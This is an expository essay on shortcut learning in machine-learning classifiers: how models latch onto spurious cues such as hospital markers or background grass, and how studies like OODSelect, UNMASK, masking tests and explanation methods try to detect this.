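The network did far better on the first two measures at the new hospital, Mount Sinai, but it was worse at telling X-rays with pneumonia from those without. Its alerts were more often correct there because pneumonia was almost thirty times as common.

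The effect can be calculated. Let π be the share of X-rays with pneumonia, s the share of those that the network flags, and t the share of the other X-rays that it correctly clears. Then the share of alerts that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − t))

For the network trained at Mount Sinai, the share of alerts that were correct fell from 48.2% there to 1.4% at the NIH. Nearly all of this fall comes from the rarity of pneumonia at the NIH. If only the rate of pneumonia had dropped, to 1.2%, and the network had still cleared 43.2% of the X-rays without pneumonia, 2.0% of its alerts would have been correct. The network's decline is easier to see in the share of X-rays without pneumonia that it cleared, which fell from 43.2% to 17.5%.

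Sensitivity (s), specificity (t) and the AUROC do not depend on how common each class is, provided the mix of cases within each class stays the same, but that mix often changes. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients and all of the Indiana ones were of outpatients, and X-rays at Mount Sinai were labeled as pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. A network may do worse at a second hospital because the disease is milder there or because the label means something slightly different. When data from several sources are pooled, these measures also depend on how common each class is at each source, as with the 0.931 above, which is an AUROC.

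### Accuracy on the line

Developers who can't test every candidate on new data would like to know whether the best model on the old data will also be the best on the new. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it usually is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data with its accuracy on data from a different source. Most models lost accuracy, but they lost it in such a regular way that the points fell close to a straight line:

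Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + constant

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. The table gives R² for some of the fits.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later re-creation of the same test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
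| ImageNet (a standard photograph collection) | A later re-creation of the same test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models already trained on ImageNet | Camera traps at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | Camera traps at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the settings changed its accuracy on both the original test data and the different data, but the two scores kept the same linear relationship.

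The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The new images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stained and photographed its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one.

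Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that other researchers have often read the line as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. The reasoning is that if models gained held-out accuracy by relying more on such features, the most accurate ones should do worst on new data, and the points should slope down.

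But models can form an upward line even when they all rely heavily on a spurious feature. Suppose every classifier in a comparison follows the grass half the time when grass and outline disagree, and they differ only in how well they recognise outlines. A classifier that gets the outline right 70% of the time scores 82.5% on the usual photographs and 60% where grass is uninformative. One that gets it right 90% of the time scores 92.5% and 70%. The points lie on a straight upward line, yet every classifier loses 22.5 points because of the grass. The line would slope down if the classifiers were equally good at outlines and differed in how much they followed the grass. The direction therefore depends on how the models differ from one another, as well as on the data.

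### When better models do worse elsewhere

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, support this point about the choice of models with experiments on Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so they also used a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and pushes them to rely on different features. This produced a wider range of models, and the downward trend was obvious. Some plots also had a rising part, as if accuracy at the new hospital had peaked and then declined while held-out accuracy continued to improve.

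They then showed how a study could miss this downward trend. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar held-out accuracy. A large study by Wenzel and others, which reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, had found a similar band on this dataset.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations to some extent on four of five further datasets, without using the method that forces models to differ. On Waterbirds, one of these datasets, held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new data peaked at different points in training. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common the pattern is. They also cite work by Liang and others, who found that the relationship between accuracy on two subgroups can follow a curve rather than a line, with the two accuracies moving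 in opposite directions among some models and together among others.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that wrong labels combined with nuisance features, meaning properties irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower limit on the error on new data under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. A plausible explanation is that a model can fit a wrongly labelled cow only by using something other than the cow. This does little damage while the irrelevant properties stay the same, but more once they change. A developer with badly labelled data therefore has less reason to assume that the best held-out score will carry over to new data.

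### OODSelect

All of these exceptions concern average accuracy over a whole new dataset, which can hide poor accuracy on part of the data, just as held-out accuracy can. Suppose the grass in the new photographs agrees with the label in 90% of cases, and candidate models differ only in how often they follow it. Average accuracy rises from 85% for the candidate that never follows the grass to 90% for the one that always does, so a plot of the averages alone would slope upward. On the tenth of the photographs where the grass is misleading, accuracy falls from 85% to zero.

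Salaudeen and colleagues designed a method, OODSelect, to search for such parts without being told which feature to look for:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the original source and measure each one's held-out accuracy.
2. Record which examples in the new dataset each model gets right.
3. Choose how many examples to select, and look for the set of that size on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their held-out accuracy.

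There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps, with a penalty if they do not add up to the chosen set size.

The researchers applied it to six benchmarks, using between 710 and 4,200 models for each. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table lists the largest reversed subset they found in each new dataset. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

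| Task and new data | Correlation on all the new data | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in the subset | Rank correlation in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, another hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
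| Everyday objects, another photograph collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps, another location | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects and animals, sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change under rank correlation, which is true for the chest X-rays, the comments, the everyday objects and the camera traps. For the fifth Camelyon17 hospital and the sketches, the rank correlation in the largest subset is positive, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the reversal there. In a smaller subset of 15,000 images from the fifth hospital, both correlation measures are negative.

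The most striking result came from chest X-rays. The models learned to tell X-rays with any abnormality from those with none, using four public collections, and were tested on a fifth. In a subset of 10,000 X-rays from the fifth collection, the correlation between the models' performance on the original data and on the new data was −0.99. In a subset of 50,000 it was still −0.83, although across the whole collection it was positive.

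A trend can reverse in three quarters of the data and still be positive overall, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how much they change. If one model is two points worse than another on 77% of the X-rays and 15 points better on the rest, it is still almost two points better on average. For the same reason, even a correlation of −0.99 could come from very small losses. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations are consistent with this but do not establish it, because at −0.46 or −0.30 many models don't follow the trend.

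The researchers then compared the selected patients with the rest. X-rays with no abnormality made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole dataset, so changed class proportions do not explain the reversal. A label for less common conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the dataset. The subset also differed in its mix of sexes and races and in the share of patients with medical devices visible on the X-ray. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. The difference between 61% and 68% supports only the weaker claim that such patients are somewhat more common where the trend reverses. To establish their conclusion, they would have to measure the models' accuracy on all patients with pleural conditions, including those the search left out.

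### Would any search find a bad subset?

One objection is that a search through so many possible subsets is bound to find one on which the good models score badly by chance. If a few of the best models happened to do poorly on the same thousand X-rays, the method would pick those X-rays.

As a control, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and calculated the reported correlations on the last 20%. Bad luck in particular models would not carry over to models that played no part in the search. The researchers also made the split stricter by keeping whole families of designs apart, so that no design used in the search appeared in the test. For the chest X-rays, the correlation became weaker but remained negative.

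In their other comparisons, random subsets of the same size nearly always had a positive correlation (about 0.84 for large sets of chest X-rays), so a smaller sample alone does not reverse the trend. Choosing the images that differed most from the training data did not by itself reverse it either, and often gave positive correlations. Independently chosen subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict. The search did not always succeed, since it found only a small reversed subset among the sketches.

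The comparison with difficult examples is less convincing. The researchers selected the examples that the most models got wrong and report correlations near zero. They conclude that their own subsets are not merely difficult. For small selections, the correlation was often exactly zero, probably because every model got every example wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. Some larger selections had clearly negative correlations, reaching −0.44 for chest X-rays and −0.51 for the fifth Camelyon17 hospital. With 5,000 images from that hospital, the correlation was −0.44 for the most difficult examples and −0.43 for those chosen by OODSelect, so difficulty could also explain the OODSelect result. With 10,000 chest X-rays, the correlations were −0.37 and −0.99, and difficulty cannot easily explain that gap.

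Wrong labels are another possible cause. An accurate model's prediction differs from a wrong label more often than a poor model's, so better models score lower on mislabelled examples. This would be true whatever the models' features or design, including for models outside the search. The most difficult examples would include mislabelled images that almost every model recognises, but not those where weak models often miss the true class and so match the wrong label. The chest X-rays came from collections with different labelling rules, so labels are probably part of the cause.

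The controls therefore make it hard to dismiss the largest reversals as luck, but they do not show that spurious features caused all of them. The researchers had language models describe what the selected images had in common, and the answers were inconsistent. Those for the camera traps included plausible features such as frost, glare and motion blur, but those for the everyday objects included the less plausible "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive overall correlation "is often" an artifact of pooling different examples. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference they wrote "can be", which fits the evidence better.

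OODSelect also needs labels for the new data and hundreds of trained models. Researchers can use it to show that a benchmark's average hides different results on part of the data, but a hospital with one model from a supplier could not run it. The researchers behind OODSelect also tested vision-language models, which handle images and text, on the selected subsets without further training. These models' accuracy on the original data correlated positively with their accuracy on the subsets, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers do not take this as evidence of robustness, because the models had not learned the task from the original data, or may have seen both datasets in training.

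### What can a tester do without new labels?

Labels for new data are often expensive, since a specialist may have to read every image. Without labels, a tester can still compare models. If two models disagree on a share d of the new examples, at least one is wrong on each of those examples, so their average error rate is at least d/2. For instance, two models that disagree on 30% of the images have an average error rate of at least 15%.

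Comparing two models' predictions on unlabelled images would have exposed the problem with Camelyon17. If one model is 95% accurate at the new hospital and another is 50% accurate, they must disagree on at least 45% of the images there. A developer who had trained both, and knew only that each scored 95% on the familiar hospitals, could have seen from this disagreement that one of them was failing badly at the new hospital, but not which one.

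Agreement between models is much weaker evidence. Two models that detect only grass agree on every photograph, even where both are wrong half the time. Using models of different designs helps only if they have learned different features. The chest X-ray subsets that reversed the trend for one family of designs also reversed it for others, though less strongly.

A tester can also look for possible shortcuts in the original data before collecting anything new. For example, Zech and colleagues ranked cases by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, and got an AUROC of 0.861. Any useful pneumonia detector has to beat that baseline, and 0.931 is much less impressive in comparison. The same check works for any recorded property that should not matter, such as the scanner, the department or the year.

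The check matters only if the model can detect that property from its input. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The laterality markers were especially informative, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

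## Can a test show directly which feature a model uses?

Finding a feature inside a network does not show that the network uses it. A network that can identify the hospital from an X-ray does not necessarily rely on the hospital when it looks for pneumonia. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. In one set of training data, 99.5% of the blond people were women and 99.5% of the others were men. Another set was much more balanced. A simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the network's internal features with an AUROC of 0.982 after the unbalanced training and 0.972 after the balanced training. Yet the network with balanced training was far more accurate on its worst subgroup, so it evidently relied on gender much less.

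To find out what a model relies on, a tester has to hide the core feature, change only the suspected feature, or examine an explanation of the model's answers.

### Hiding the core feature

If a model still does well when the core feature is removed from its input, the input must contain some other clue to the answer. For text tasks, researchers call this test a partial-input baseline. For example, judging whether one sentence implies another requires reading both, so a model trained on only the second sentences should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the wording of those sentences predicts some of the labels.

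Negation is a likely clue to the label in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled "implies", "contradicts" or "neither". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. If a third of the pairs without the word are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. The options-only test of multiple-choice questions, the missing-image tests and the topic-label baseline for fake news all work the same way.

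A partial-input baseline shows that a cue is available in the data, but a model trained on the full input might ignore it. The baseline also misses cues that depend on both parts of the input. For example, it misses the word overlap that BERT uses as a shortcut, because the second sentence alone doesn't show whether its words appear in the first.

With images, testers cover the relevant region. If they cover the exact shape of a cow, the outline still shows that there was a cow. A rectangular box hides the outline, but photographs without a cow then need a box too, or a model could predict the label from the box.

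Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested networks in this way on 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest dataset. They trained separate networks on whole X-rays, on the lungs alone and on everything except the lungs, which they covered either along their outline or with a box. Networks trained and tested on images with a box over the lungs still had an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 and 0.72. The rest of the image therefore seems to contain clues beyond those three facts.

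The researchers then tested networks trained on whole X-rays on images with parts covered. For all five conditions studied, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. When the images showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the networks scored close to chance or below it for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis.

Some of this has innocent explanations. One of the five conditions was an enlarged heart, which remains partly visible when the lungs are covered, and fluid from an effusion can lie outside the lungs' outline. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read some of the images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found only 2 of the 35 cases, one of which was an enlarged heart. But the resident also had difficulty with the whole images, partly because nothing showed the direction of the beam, so this check is weaker than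 it looks.

Hiding the core feature can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a classifier follows the cow's outline whenever it is visible and uses the grass only when it isn't. With every cow hidden, the classifier could score 95% from the grass alone, even though the grass never affects its answer when a cow's outline is visible. Images with a large black area are also unlike ordinary training data, so a low score may only mean that the network cannot handle such images. Training a network on covered images avoids this problem, but the test then examines a different network from the one a hospital would use.

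The same researchers studied glaucoma, an eye disease, in 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They compare the size of the disc with the size of the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre.

| Visible part in training and testing | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything outside a box around the disc | 0.44 |
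| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |

The networks did best with the disc alone and close to chance without it, as they should, but they could still have relied on the wrong property of the disc, such as its size. A large disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, although clinicians too are more likely to mistake a large disc for a diseased one. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUROC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0, which shows that this network was extremely sensitive to the size of the visible area.

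This does not prove that the model judged ordinary images by disc size, because the enlarged area also included a ring of retina absent from its training images. But it shows why a good result on a masking test is limited reassurance, since covering a region can reveal only the cues outside it.

### Changing only the suspected feature

Pfungst tested his explanation of Clever Hans by making the head movement himself while the question stayed the same. Testers can do this with a model by adding a cue to its input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure the result with what they call the spurious score. If f(x) is the model's answer for an image x without the cue, and c is the class that the cue goes with in training, then

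spurious score = P(f(x with the cue added) = c | f(x) ≠ c)

The tester takes images that the model does not assign to class c, adds the cue to each, and counts the share that the model now assigns to c. In one experiment, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto training X-rays of children's hands, but only those of children who had not reached puberty. A network that had learned this shortcut would assign almost any hand with a tag to the youngest group. The researchers counted a network as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

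The grass detector scores 1 and the outline detector scores 0. A classifier that follows the grass in a random half of disagreements scores about 0.55 on the blurred photographs. That score falls between the two cut-offs, so it is more informative than a verdict of "spurious" or "normal".

Unlike accuracy, the spurious score requires no correct labels, because it compares the model's answers with each other. It also works when the test data contain no conflicting cases, because the tester creates them. DeGrave and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they swapped markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

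The tester has to know which feature to change and be able to change it without altering anything else. If pasting grass into a photograph also makes it brighter, the classifier may be reacting to the brightness. A control edit helps, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped for comparison. Chen and colleagues altered faces with an image generator, which can slightly change the eyebrows or shading when it changes the glasses, so they ignored small side effects when an edit clearly changed the glasses. Their method tries the generator's most influential controls one by one, so nobody has to name the feature first, but it can test only properties that those controls change.

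A changed answer also does not prove that the model was wrong to use the feature. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately requires knowledge of the subject.

In a contrast set, the tester instead makes a small change to the core feature, so that the right answer changes, and leaves the rest alone. For example, an editor could remove the cow from a photograph of a meadow. The grass detector would still answer "cow". If the originals all show cows on grass, it gets every original right and every edited version wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Testers therefore often count a pair as correct only if both answers are right, which would give the grass detector a score of zero. Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2 in a similar way, using words of opposite meaning.

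Failure on a contrast set shows that a model did not respond properly to the core feature, but it does not show which feature the model used instead. A flawed edit can also cause the failure. For example, if an editor removes a cow from a photograph but leaves its shadow, a classifier might answer "cow" because of the shadow.

### UNMASK

All these tests are easier for someone who already suspects a particular cue. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to find text cues that nobody has named. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The researchers run the code on the training data, keep the patterns that occur with a label more often than expected by chance, and recheck them on a separate part of the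 data.

So far, the procedure has found only correlations. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, the researchers have a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. A second language model checks each rewrite. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls. They count the pattern as used if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum of 0.03.

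On MNLI, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training. The results were the same with three random seeds. In one pattern, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern had an odds ratio of 10.01 but failed the test for both models, so a strong correlation in the data was not enough to predict what a model had learned.

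Rewriting can cause false alarms if it changes the right answer. The researchers checked 100 accepted rewritings and found that 94 had kept the original label. In the worst case, a perfect classifier's probability for the original label would drop from 1 to 0 on the other six. This would lower its average by 0.06, twice the minimum, even though it used only the meaning. The researchers have some evidence that this is not a general problem. On two collections of film reviews, the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could check, and the average changes were below 0.01.

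They expected this result because the patterns were words that express an opinion, and replacing one such word with another of the same kind does not change a review's meaning. The result is a useful control, but it covers one model with one seed. It also does not mean that the classifier ignored such words.

One example may also contain several patterns. The language model then removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten selected patterns passed when the language model could remove several at once. When the language model had to remove one and keep the others, nine passed for BERT.

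Six of the ten patterns involved words for groups of people, such as religious or ethnic groups, and a classifier that treated such words as toxic would have a serious fault. Another pattern was derogatory language, which is relevant to toxicity. UNMASK can provide evidence that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

As a further check, the researchers retrained BERT's last layer on comments balanced for the nine confirmed patterns, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for the words most strongly associated with the labels found only insults and none of the words for groups of people.

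UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code. It might find the word "said" in the fake-news articles, but not a news agency's style as a whole.

### Looking at explanations

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave its answer, and early demonstrations were encouraging. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Ribeiro and others used one called LIME in 2016 to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Chen and colleagues describe a method that Lapuschkin and others published in 2019 for examining many images at once. It makes a saliency map for each image, then groups similar maps. A person can look through a few groups and may notice an odd strategy they hadn't suspected.

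Snow is easy to see in a heatmap and easy to recognise as irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also help when the user does not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognise dog breeds. Some of the networks relied on a cue that the researchers had added, which was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They tried three types of explanation:

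- Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that affected the answer, as saliency maps do.
- Concept activation measures how much an answer depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user has defined.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

The researchers compared saliency maps of images that contained the tag with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical. The table compares faulty networks, which relied on the tag, with sound ones, which did not.

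| Attribution method | Bone age, faulty | Bone age, sound | Dog breeds, faulty | Dog breeds, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the sound network's plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely than the faulty network's did. A user who rejected a network because its map highlighted the tag could easily have rejected a sound one.

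If the image has no tag, the map has nothing to highlight. The researchers compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on such images and concluded that they would not alert a user. The figures support this less clearly than the paper suggests. For bone age, three of the four methods had similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers' scale describes as weak, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has only one network and can't tell whether its maps are unusual. When the cue was a blurred background, the attribution methods performed poorly even on images that contained it.

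Concept activation detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms. It did not detect reliance on the blur, and testing for concepts unrelated to the added cues gave no warning of a fault. Training-point ranking listed more images with the cue when the network was faulty, but a user has to choose the right test image and recognise what the listed images have in common.

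The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the conditions included a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
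| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty classifiers only when they had both a warning and concept activation. Without a warning, the median rating fell from 4 for sound classifiers to 3 for faulty ones when people had saliency maps or concept activation, so they may have noticed a difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer might still release the classifier.

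Simpler or more accurate maps might not be enough. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine-learning experience which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. People chose correctly 67.8% of the time without maps. Another group, shown artificial maps designed to reveal the answer, chose correctly 75.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. More people in this group mentioned that one network responded to other vehicles, but this did not reliably improve their choices. The study was small and did not involve spurious correlations, so it is only indirect evidence.

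A heatmap also shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which property of those parts the network used. Sourget and colleagues' heatmaps for the glaucoma networks highlighted the optic disc, among other areas, as a doctor would hope. The maps could not show whether the networks had compared the cup with the disc or only measured the disc.

### Explanations for a whole dataset

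Newer methods combine explanations from many examples so that a person doesn't have to study them one by one. Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, compares three networks. The first is the network under test, such as a detector of pleural effusion. The second is trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The third is trained on the original task, using data in which effusion and sex are roughly independent.

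For each network, the method makes heatmaps of the test images, divides them into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank over all images. A partial correlation measures how similar the effusion detector's ranking is to the sex classifier's after accounting for the balanced network's ranking. If the two are still similar, the effusion detector is probably using cues to the patient's sex.

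The researchers tested OSCAR on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. When conflicting cases made up only 0.5% of the training images for faces or chest X-rays, the partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As that share rose to 40%, the correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. Reducing the influence of the suspicious regions raised one hair-colour classifier's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%, while changing randomly chosen regions had no clear benefit. On chest X-rays, reducing the suspicious regions' influence helped one network slightly and made another slightly worse.

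The limit that Adebayo and colleagues found applies only partly to OSCAR, which can work when the cue is invisible to people and nobody knows where it is. But someone must suspect the attribute and have labels for it, so OSCAR would not discover an unexpected hospital tag. With those labels, a tester can also measure worst-group accuracy, which often reveals the fault without heatmaps. OSCAR's main addition is to show where the cues are. It needs aligned images, so that a region shows the same thing in each, and it depends on the quality of the heatmaps. It can also raise a false alarm if two networks use the same region for different reasons and the balanced network does not fully account for the overlap.

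*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method for sound recordings that does not require anyone to name the cue. The method silences different parts of a clip to find the moments that most affect the classifier's answer. Six audio-language models then describe only those moments. A language model summarises the descriptions of 30 clips from each class as a short list of recurring sounds, and the method keeps a sound if at least three of the six audio models agree on it.

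To check whether each classifier had learned the shortcut, the researchers used real recordings in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. They compared the classifier's performance with and without the accompanying sound.

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Shortcut learned? | Relevant description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | "Laughter" |
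| Car | Male speech | Yes | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | No | None |

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, as "continuous sound", which is vague but might lead someone to listen to the clips and recognise it. None of the accompanying sounds appeared in the lists for classifiers trained without them.

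Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but the lists contained some strange entries, such as "beep" and "explosion" for the applause classifier trained without laughter. The beep may have been music that the method had cut off abruptly, and the explosion was probably the applause itself. Someone who did not know how the researchers had built the data would have had to investigate both. The method also works only if the cue is audible in the chosen clips and an audio model can describe it. A faint hum from one microphone might meet neither condition, and if it ran through the whole clip, no particular moment would stand out.

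This method therefore comes closer than OSCAR to finding an unknown cue, at least when the cue is a distinct and common sound. The sounds it lists are best treated as candidates for a direct test. If "laughter" appears in the list for applause, a developer can add laughter to clips without applause and count how often the classifier changes its answer.
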